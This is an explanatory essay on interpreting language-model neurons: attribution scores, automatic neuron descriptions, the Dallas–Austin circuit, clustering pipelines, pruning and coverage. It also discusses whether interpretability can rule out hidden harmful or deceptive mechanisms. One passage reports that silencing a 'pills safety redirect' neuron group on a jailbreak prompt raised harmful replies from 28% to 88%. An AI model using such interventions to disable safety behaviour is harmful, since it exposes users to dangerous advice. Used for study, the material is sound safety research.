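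Arora and colleagues kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum. Unlike the grammar sentences, these questions have no partner sentence to subtract, so the score measures each activation's distance from zero. A neuron with a large, steady activation across prompts can therefore pass this threshold easily.

Twelve neurons, each in a different layer, passed on every dataset and at many token positions. Arora and colleagues left them out by hand, because neurons that are always active did not seem to carry information about the particular task. That makes the list easier to read, but the twelve are not minor. In another experiment in the same paper, the model had to fill in a user's gender in an imaginary Wikipedia biography. The results include seven of the twelve, with average scores of about 3% to 14%, up to 27 times the threshold. (These percentages overlap, because RelP credits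 the same signal again in each layer it passes through.)

The scores also varied with the answer. For six of the seven neurons, a prompt that led to "non-binary" scored lower at least 95% of the time than a prompt that led to another answer. So a neuron can be active on every prompt and still affect the answer more on some prompts than on others. None of the seven has a usable description, so a reader could not have interpreted them anyway.

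### From 257 to 23

The remaining 257 neurons are about one in 1,800 of the model's total. Arora and colleagues chose 23 of these that had particularly meaningful descriptions, so the result depends heavily on how good the descriptions are.

The descriptions come from Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They ran the model on a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and collected the excerpts on which each neuron had its most positive and most negative activations. For each neuron and each sign of activation, a language model read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the tokens with the strongest activations highlighted, and drafted 25 descriptions (20, according to Arora and colleagues).

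The second model, the simulator, tested each draft on 25 new excerpts, 20 on which the neuron fires strongly and five random ones. A draft's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. For one neuron in the last layer, five sample drafts scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The highest-scoring draft listed word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", while a lower-scoring one described the same excerpts as "technical or context-specific words".

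Describing all the neurons cost about $21,000. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description to improve its score. However, the score mostly measures how well a description fits the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution sometimes activate more weakly on the prompt under study, and the description may not cover those weaker activations.

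As with the "John" neuron, a description of when a neuron fires can miss what it does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based only on activating inputs fail to capture a unit's causal effect. Arora and colleagues found a similar problem with addition. One neuron's score identified sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, but its description is about the word "and" before lists, so anyone choosing neurons for the addition task by their descriptions would have left it out.

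The 23 neurons for Dallas fall into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (counted from 0) | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | "Capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | "State" in English and other languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | |
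| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | All include the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | Words ending in "un" |

The order of the layers roughly fits the expected reasoning, since the Dallas neurons come early and the neurons for saying "Austin" come last. But some neurons' descriptions don't support their group names. The Dallas group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the Austin group includes one for words ending in "un". These neurons may well play those roles on this prompt, even though their descriptions don't show it.

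Arora and colleagues consider it striking that their groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Arora and colleagues already knew the categories when they read the neuron descriptions. A reader looking for "Texas" and "say a capital" among 257 neurons has a good chance of finding a few that fit. The explanation uses 23 of the neurons and leaves out the other 234, about 91% of the list. A fairer test would be to have a second reader group all 257 without knowing the categories.

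### Changing the neurons' activations

Arora and colleagues then checked the groups on the full network by steering, which means multiplying a group's activations by a number $\alpha$ and letting the rest of the model respond:

$$h'_j = \alpha\, h_j$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ is zero ablation, setting it to 2 doubles the activation, and a negative value reverses the activation's sign. For each group, the researchers chose one value between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's top prediction. For five of the six groups, the prediction changed in a way that fitted the group's name. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model still answered with a state capital, but of another state.

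Changing the six neurons in the state group did not alter the top prediction, even though no other group has more neurons. Perhaps these neurons are not necessary for this question, or others compensate for them. A high score and a relevant description were not enough to predict the effect of changing these neurons.

The five positive results show that the groups can influence the answer. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally computes it, because multiplying a neuron's usual activation by a value such as −4 reverses its sign and makes it four times as large. An intervention that strong could change the answer even if silencing the neurons would not. The researchers also did not steer random groups of the same size for comparison.

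Their test of a single neuron is more convincing. They steered neuron 8,079 of layer 23, which has the highest score in the "say a capital" group, on all 50 questions with values from 0 to 2. This flipped the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of them. A model that answers "Texas" has already worked out the state and failed only at the last step. The neuron's description, the word "is" in statements about state capitals, would not have revealed this role.

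None of these checks measures sufficiency. Arora and colleagues do not give a faithfulness score for the 257 neurons or for the 23, so their results do not show how much of the preference for "Austin" would remain if only those neurons worked normally. The 200 neurons that reproduced the grammar behaviour do not answer this question, because they came from another task and from the base version of the model. For the Dallas question, the evidence from the full network comes from the steering results. The researchers relied on their own judgement to leave out the 12 neurons, choose the 23 and name the groups.

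### Testing the connections separately

A diagram of the Dallas circuit also needs arrows between neurons, such as the one from the Dallas group to the Texas group. Steering each group and recording only the final answer cannot confirm these arrows, because the two groups could affect the answer by separate routes.

Arora and colleagues score a connection by how much of the output passes through it. Suppose a source neuron $s$ supplies $c_{s \to t}$ of the activation $h_t$ of a later target neuron, and the target's own score is $s_t$. The connection's score is

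$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{c_{s \to t}}{h_t}\, s_t$$

If the target has an activation of 2.0, of which 0.5 comes from the source, and a score of 0.8, then a quarter of that score, 0.2, passes through this connection.

They compared two ways of computing $c_{s \to t}$ with RelP. One counts every route from source to target, including routes through other neurons. The other blocks the MLPs in between and counts only the direct effect. The direct version is better for drawing arrows, because the first version draws an extra arrow from A to C when A affects C only through B.

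They tested the scores on the subject-verb sentences by keeping the strongest connections among the top 1,000 neurons and dropping any neuron that lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. With the direct version of RelP, about 100,000 of up to 500,000 connections were enough for more than 80% faithfulness. That version did better than both the all-routes version and Integrated Gradients.

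The paper describes 100,000 as 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of 500,000. The 10% would fit a total of one million, reached by counting each pair of neurons in both directions, although a signal can only travel from the earlier layer to the later one. More importantly, the experiment validates the scoring method on grammar but does not test any arrow in the Dallas diagram. A direct test would suppress the Dallas neurons and check whether the Texas neurons' activations fall.

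### What the later pipeline automates

Reading 257 descriptions is slow, and two readers may group the neurons differently. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same scoring step and threshold but uses software to group and describe the neurons.

For each neuron on each prompt, ADAG computes an attribution profile, which lists how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the top output logits. Arora and colleagues argue that the older descriptions focus too much on the words near where a neuron fires. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers.

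The software then compares every pair of neurons. Let $a$ be the similarity of their input lists and $b$ the similarity of their output lists, each at most 1, with negative values set to zero. The combined similarity is

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

averaged over the prompts on which both neurons appear. Two neurons with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$ get 0.45, lower than their ordinary average of 0.6. If both neurons respond to "Dallas" but one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, $b$ is zero and so is the combined similarity. A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, but a person still sets the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals questions.

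Language models draft a description of each group's inputs and another of its outputs, and simulators select the best drafts. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the original six plus "location" and "say a location". The automatic descriptions scored about as well as the expert's on inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better on outputs (0.81 against 0.65), but each automatic score is the best of 20 attempts, which favours the software.

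Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, point out that researchers often do not validate automatic labels by intervention. Arora and colleagues did so by setting each group's activations to zero on the Dallas prompt. These are some of the results:

| Group set to zero (automatic label) | Most likely answer | Second most likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin, 96.5% | |
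| Capital city first token | Texas, 93.4% | Oklahoma, 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| Capital city initiation | Austin, 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
| Not southern capitals | Austin, 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |
| Iowa Cedar Rapids | Austin, 96.1% | Texas, 1.8% |

Only one of the 25 groups tested on this prompt changed the top answer. In the earlier study five of six did, but the researchers hand-picked those groups and could choose how strongly to steer them. The "Dallas Texas" group is the closest to the middle step of the reasoning. Without it, the model moves towards "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta", as expected if the group helps to identify the state. "Austin" still comes first, so other neurons must supply some of the same information.

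On another question, whose right answer is Atlanta, one neuron group's label predicted the effect of silencing it. The model put "Georgia" first in 19 of the 20 ablations. The exception was the group labeled "state name bias". Silencing it put "Atlanta" first, with 43.6% against 34.0%.

Some group labels differ between the ablation results and the list of full descriptions. Group 0 is "western state capitals" in the first and "Montana capitals" in the second, and group 14 is "Huntington state names" in the first and "West North" in the second. Many of the groups for Dallas also concern other states and have almost no effect, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge, so a person still has to decide which ones matter.

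The capitals questions are an easy test because researchers already knew what to expect. Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a jailbreak prompt that gets the model to give harmful advice about taking pills. They had no earlier circuit to guide them in this case. They sorted the neurons into 20 groups. Silencing one group, 13 neurons labeled "pills safety redirect", raised the share of harmful replies from 28% to 88%, though 21% of the replies became incoherent.

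Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method, in which a language model reads the descriptions and sorts the units into groups. On 100 capitals prompts, it produced a group for the middle step, the state, in 97. This result measures how reliably the method finds such a group, and an intervention would still be needed to show that the model being studied relies on it. The annotating model can also work out "Texas" from a question about Dallas, so, like the human readers, it may know what to look for. Patel and colleagues also used the method to annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, and a second model flagged the ones worth a person's attention.

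## What a mask leaves out

The 23 neurons in the Dallas diagram explain part of one answer to one question. Coverage is how much of the model's workings such an analysis accounts for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists coverage with faithfulness and human legibility as qualities researchers must balance when they judge an explanation. They can measure coverage by the share of the network's parts they examined, the share of the model's input text on which their findings hold, and which of the model's abilities the findings concern.

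An analysis can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They tested the six on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an" and compared predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical. If the full model is certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means the altered model gives that token a probability of about 50%, and a value of 5 means less than 1%.

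The median KL divergence was 4.99 with the six neurons silenced. It was 0.053 when the six were working and all but four of the other 86,010 neurons in the same layers were silenced. The group therefore covers its own kind of input well, but it includes only six of the model's 458,752 neurons and concerns one rule of English. After "there", a different group of nine neurons controls the choice between "is" and "are".

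### How much ordinary text small groups explain

Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire searched for groups of neurons without choosing the word "an" in advance. They ran the model on 10 million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and picked the five neurons in each layer with the highest activation-times-gradient scores on each prompt. They linked neurons that were picked together far more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then used a clustering algorithm to divide them into groups. This produced thousands of groups of at most 128 neurons, which they tested on another 10 million prompts.

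A group counts as explaining a prompt if it passes three tests within some of the layers it spans. Zeroing the group must change the prediction a lot (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Zeroing the other neurons in those layers must change it little (at most 0.2). Zeroing the group and the other neurons together must change it a lot, because any group would look sufficient if those layers hardly mattered on the prompt. The last two tests do not zero the model's 17 "always on" neurons, each of which is among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

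| What a group has to explain | Share of new prompts |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
| At least one layer, with 16 neurons or fewer | 6.7% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, random groups as a control | 3% |

For about nine prompts in ten, the method found no group that passed. Where it did find one, the explanation usually covers fewer than half of the model's 32 layers, and the neurons in the other layers and all the attention heads worked normally. Shilov and colleagues point out that the 10.3% success rate is not an upper limit, since their search depends on the text they used and on the clustering settings. They also left out the final two layers and examined only the last token of each prompt, so for "2+5=" they would miss any neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at those tokens.

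The coverage is also uneven across behaviours. A language model sorted the groups from one clustering setting into types:

| Type of behaviour | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "make up" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Making one particular token less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

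A single setting explained at most 5.7% of all prompts, so the groups for retrieval and computation explain less than 0.2%. A researcher who wants to know how a model recalls facts or does arithmetic would learn much less from these groups than they might expect from the 10.3% figure.

### Groups that work on other questions

A group of neurons can matter for many inputs because it has little to do with their content. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and chose the 12 neurons whose removal was expected to hurt the right answer most. Zeroing them cut the logit difference by 27% on these questions and by 24% on ten new ones. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

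The answer depends on the 12 neurons, and so far they look like a mechanism for answering questions about capitals, but there is no sign that they hold information specific to Paris. When Yavuz gave them the activations they had on other capital questions, the logit difference hardly changed. Their activations are nearly constant, like those of neuron C in the four-neuron layer.

Other groups in the same study did depend on the question, and their coverage was much narrower. In Cammarata's essay, removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz followed this up by writing similar two-step questions for smaller models. For each question, Yavuz found 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from the question's first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Qwen3-1.7B then began its answer with the name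 that answered the first step in 9 of 11 cases.

Each group of neurons also worked on rewordings of its own question but had a much weaker effect on the other questions. The sample is small, and part of the effect comes from disruption alone, since activations from an unrelated question also lowered the logit difference substantially. Researchers who report such a group should still say whether it applies to one question or to a whole class of them.

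### Neurons too weak to rank

A neuron left off a list may still be important. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated MLP neurons in a model that has 250,880 of them and measured how much worse the model predicted the tokens of written-out reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest effect distinguishable from rounding error. Neuron rankings computed separately on two halves of the data agreed no better than noise.

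They then ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing a whole group made predictions worse in 90% of cases. Yet in all 50 groups, the neurons' individual effects added up to a negative number, which implied that removing the group should improve predictions. A mask that dropped these neurons because of their individual scores would therefore usually make predictions worse. The shortlist approach works best when a few neurons stand out, as they do in the grammar tasks, and this result suggests that reasoning may be different.

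### Dropping activations instead of neurons

Tigges and colleagues ran their ablation on a whole model instead of one behaviour. Dropping the weakest 92.2% of mixture-of-experts activations in each forward pass raised the loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

This result supports reading each neuron at its extremes (above the 97th percentile of its own range or below the 3rd), but it doesn't provide a short list of neurons to read or show that 92% of the neurons are dispensable. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and each fires strongly on a different one of three tokens. Keeping only the strongest activation on each token removes six of the nine activations but none of the neurons.

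The neurons' written descriptions have the same limit, since they generally predicted weak activations less well than strong ones. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron, but that figure covers only strong activations.

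Weak activations often have a looser meaning than strong ones. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines of the period. Judging by the 2.9% figure, these weaker activations matter little on average text, but a particular ability could still depend on them.

#### Double-negative activations

Reasoning may be such an ability. Tigges and colleagues describe the effects on the model's capabilities as modest in their abstract, but one of their headings is "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations". The heading implies that removing weak activations harms reasoning, and that restoring some of them repairs at least part of the harm.

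"Double-negative" most naturally refers to a neuron whose two readings of the residual stream are both negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for studying gated neurons, point out that the two readings have four possible combinations of signs, which can have quite different functions. With the formula for a gated neuron from the first section, the combinations look like this:

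| Gate reading | Second reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1.3 | 2 | −0.56 |
| −1.3 | −2 | 0.56 |

SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so when the gate reading is negative, the activation is at most 0.28 times the size of the second reading. Double-negative activations therefore tend to be weak, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will drop most of them. Activations in the last row also have the same sign as those in the first, so sorting a neuron's activations only by sign will mix the two cases.

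Weak activations of this kind can matter a great deal. According to *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025), many interpretability methods still treat a neuron as inactive when the input to its nonlinear function is negative, a habit from older models in which this was true. The paper reports that zeroing only these negative inputs in a small, specially chosen set of neurons made the models' grammar much worse, while doing the same to many more neurons outside the set left it largely intact. On tests unrelated to grammar, the same change did more damage in the larger group. An average over ordinary text can miss a loss this specific to one ability.

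### What an average loss can hide

To see how much a 2.9% rise could conceal, assume that the average loss before the ablation was 2.0. The rise is then 0.058 per token. If it falls evenly on a share $s$ of the tokens and the rest are unaffected, the right token on each affected position becomes less likely by a factor of

$$e^{0.058/s}$$

| Share of tokens affected | Extra loss on each | Right token becomes less likely by a factor of |
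|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.058 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 5.8 | 330 |

The average is the same in every row. In the first row, the model is almost unharmed. In the last, a token's probability drops from 90% to about 0.3%, so the model would almost certainly choose a different one. If 1% of positions were affected at random, a 500-token solution to a mathematics problem would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$), and one wrong digit can spoil such a solution. We can't tell from the average which row is closest to the truth.

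The hidden damage can be even larger if the model improves on other tokens. *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training small models to imitate a slightly better one of the same size. When a student model learned from only the teacher's five most likely tokens instead of its full set of probabilities, its loss on typical tokens (the median) fell from 0.632 to 0.525, but its loss on difficult tokens (the 95th percentile) rose from 5.73 to 7.82.

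Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the 95th percentile beside the mean. This may not be enough for a neuron mask, because damage confined to 1% of tokens could fall entirely above the 95th percentile and barely change it. A better check would calculate each token's change in loss, then report the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of that change and show the worst cases.

#### Which inputs a smaller network gets wrong

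Researchers have seen concentrated damage in pruned networks for years. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers and gradually removed up to 90% of their weights during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate its effect from random variation.

Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, only from 76.68% to 72.60%. But for 637 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average did. That is far more than the roughly 50 classes expected to pass this significance test by chance, whereas only 68 passed after 30% of the weights were removed, which is weak evidence of an uneven effect. On 10.27% of the test images, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the original networks.

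The affected images were hard even before pruning. The original networks classified 39.81% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues showed 85 people affected and unaffected images without telling them which were which. The participants judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. They also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. So pruning changed some guesses about ambiguous images, but much of its effect was to weaken the ability to make fine distinctions.

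The pattern also appears in text. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) pruned BERT, an early language model, with eight methods. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing half of the model's parameters changed BERT's most common answer on between 5% and 26% of the sentence pairs, depending on the method. Across their tasks, the affected texts tended to be longer and more complex. Pruning weights differs from masking neurons, and in both studies the networks continued to train, which gave them a chance to recover that a masked network does not get.

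#### The worst prompts for a circuit

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. They tested three published circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, including the one for the Mary and John sentences. For each circuit, they paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 other prompts that supplied the replacement activations, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model on all million combinations.

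For the Mary and John circuit, the median was 5.12, the 99th percentile was 9.25 and the worst value was 14.64. The worst cases often involved Mary giving John a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences but become active when the object is romantic. If so, a researcher who tested only sentences about apples would have no reason to include those parts.

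This circuit does not match the model on typical combinations either, with a median of 5.12. This is partly because the replacement prompts differed in the object and the place as well as the names, a harsher test than the original one. A circuit for comparing years did much better, giving the same most likely answer as the full model even in its ten worst cases.

They also derived how many prompts it takes to measure rare failures. With $n$ independent prompts, the chance that the largest error in the sample is at least as large as the true $p$-th percentile is $1 - p^n$. For 95% confidence, this requires 59 prompts for the 95th percentile, 299 for the 99th and 2,995 for the 99.9th. Many circuit studies use fewer than 299 test prompts. The guarantee covers only prompts of the kind in the sample. The Mary and John set has eight possible objects, so no number of prompts from it would show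 what the circuit does with a ninth.

### Random samples and selected sets

Some claims about a network don't need a large share of its neurons, only a fair sample of them. One is Cammarata's estimate, reported by the Hindustan Times, that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning. It comes from a random sample, in which every neuron had the same chance of selection, so it applies to all 307,200. The margin of error for a sample of 500 is

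$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

So about 66% to 74% of all the neurons, or 203,000 to 227,000, would pass the same judgement. This range accounts for sampling error but not for disagreement over what counts as one meaning.

A set of 500 neurons chosen for their importance would not support any such estimate. Importance scores favour neurons with strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions predict strong activations best. A selected set would therefore probably look more readable than the network as a whole. The bias is larger in the Dallas diagram, because Arora and colleagues chose its 23 neurons partly for their meaningful descriptions. Being able to understand those 23 does not show whether the other 234 neurons that passed the threshold are understandable.

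A random sample, by contrast, can easily miss a particular mechanism. The chance that 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL would include any member of a six-neuron group like the one for "an" is about 1%. Even a type of neuron with 1,800 members would have about a 5% chance of being absent from the sample. An importance ranking is better for finding mechanisms, but it can't be used to estimate what share of neurons is readable, as a random sample can.

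A researcher can study a random sample of the kept neurons and another of the dropped ones, and report the two results separately. If the dropped neurons are much harder to interpret, the mask has left out the difficult part of the network.

### Attention and the rest of the network

A neuron mask has entries only for neurons in the MLPs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLPs contain about 70% of the model's 8 billion weights. Attention accounts for about 17%, and the tables that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to scores account for the remaining 13%.

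Only attention moves information between positions, so it matters more than its share of the weights suggests. Shilov and colleagues found seven neurons, in four layers between 23 and 27, that the model needs to repeat a name from earlier in a text. On a prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model continues "should check the" with "Delta", but with the seven neurons zeroed it produces "location". The neurons cannot have fetched "Delta" themselves, so some attention head must have brought information about it to the last token, a step that a list of the seven neurons leaves out. Earlier researchers had identified heads that copy in this way, but Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the neurons work with them.

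Attention can also make a neuron respond to the surrounding text rather than to a single word. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studied heads in GPT-2 small that collect information from a wide stretch of earlier text without depending much on any particular word. The researchers combined several of these heads into an approximate summary of that text and used it to find first-layer neurons that respond to context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. A mask could select this neuron, and its description could be accurate, but an explanation of how it works would have to include the heads that collect the information.

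Researchers can usually measure the effect of a single attention head, even where a single neuron's effect is too small to measure. The study that found this limit for neurons also reports that individual heads matter a great deal for reasoning. A head is much larger than a neuron, writing 128 numbers at each position instead of one. In a model of this kind, an analysis limited to MLP neurons may omit the parts whose effects are easiest to confirm.

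### Whether reading most neurons is enough

Neel Nanda objects that understanding part of what neurons do cannot guarantee a complete picture. His objection concerns the last few gaps in coverage. In his example, the neurons for pointed objects and for socks are dangerous only when they fire together. The objection matters most to people who want to use interpretability for safety, because they want to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism.

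A mask leaves out the neurons that nobody can interpret. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B remain unexplained. At the same rate, Llama 3.1 8B, with two poles for each of its 458,752 neurons, would have between 18,000 and 37,000 unexplained poles. The group for "an" needs only six neurons, so the unexplained poles could include thousands of mechanisms of that size.

The other gap would remain even if every neuron had a correct description, because the danger in Nanda's example lies in a combination of neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 10<sup>11</sup> pairs of neurons and more than 10<sup>16</sup> groups of three. The harmless group for "an" shows why studying neurons one at a time is not enough. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passed their tests and removed its six neurons in every possible combination. Removing any one of them left the KL divergence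 between 0.06 and 0.07, no worse than with all six working, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. They could test all 64 combinations because they already knew which six neurons to examine.

Testing on more text may still miss a rare combination. If a combination occurs once in a billion prompts, a search over 10 million random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

Cammarata gives the best reply, in an essay passage that thezvi quotes at length. He argues that as researchers explain more of a network, each explanation limits what its neighbours can mean, much as the filled squares of a crossword limit the remaining words. Explaining the entire network could therefore be easier than explaining only the parts that matter most to researchers. On this view, a researcher worried about deception should map the whole model before looking for the parts that contribute to deception. This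 is also an argument against relying on neuron masks, since a mask hides most of the neighbours that would constrain an explanation.

The reply partly answers the socks example. For the combination to do anything, some later part of the model must respond to it, and that part is also on the map. Cammarata applies this reasoning to an image model in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata found that no later neuron used the combination, although researchers had taken the spread as evidence that the car feature was hidden there. Likewise, a complete map would show whether any neuron responds to pointed objects together with socks.

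But the map would have to be nearly complete before it could rule anything out. Researchers describe a neuron using texts that make it fire. If pointed objects and socks never appeared together in those texts, the description of the later neuron would omit its dangerous role. The weights would still contain the connection, so a researcher could in principle find it without the right text, but only by checking how that neuron responds to combinations of its many inputs.

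Cammarata calls the strongest version of the claim, that this kind of study might be most of what the field needs, highly speculative. thezvi considers the essay a solid contribution but concludes that it does not show interpretability will soon be solved.

How serious the objection is depends on the claim. Partial coverage is enough to show that a model contains a harmful mechanism, because a researcher has to find only one set of neurons and demonstrate its effect. To show that a model contains no harmful mechanism, the researcher would need to account for the unexplained neurons, the combinations and the attention heads, on inputs that may not appear in any test set.
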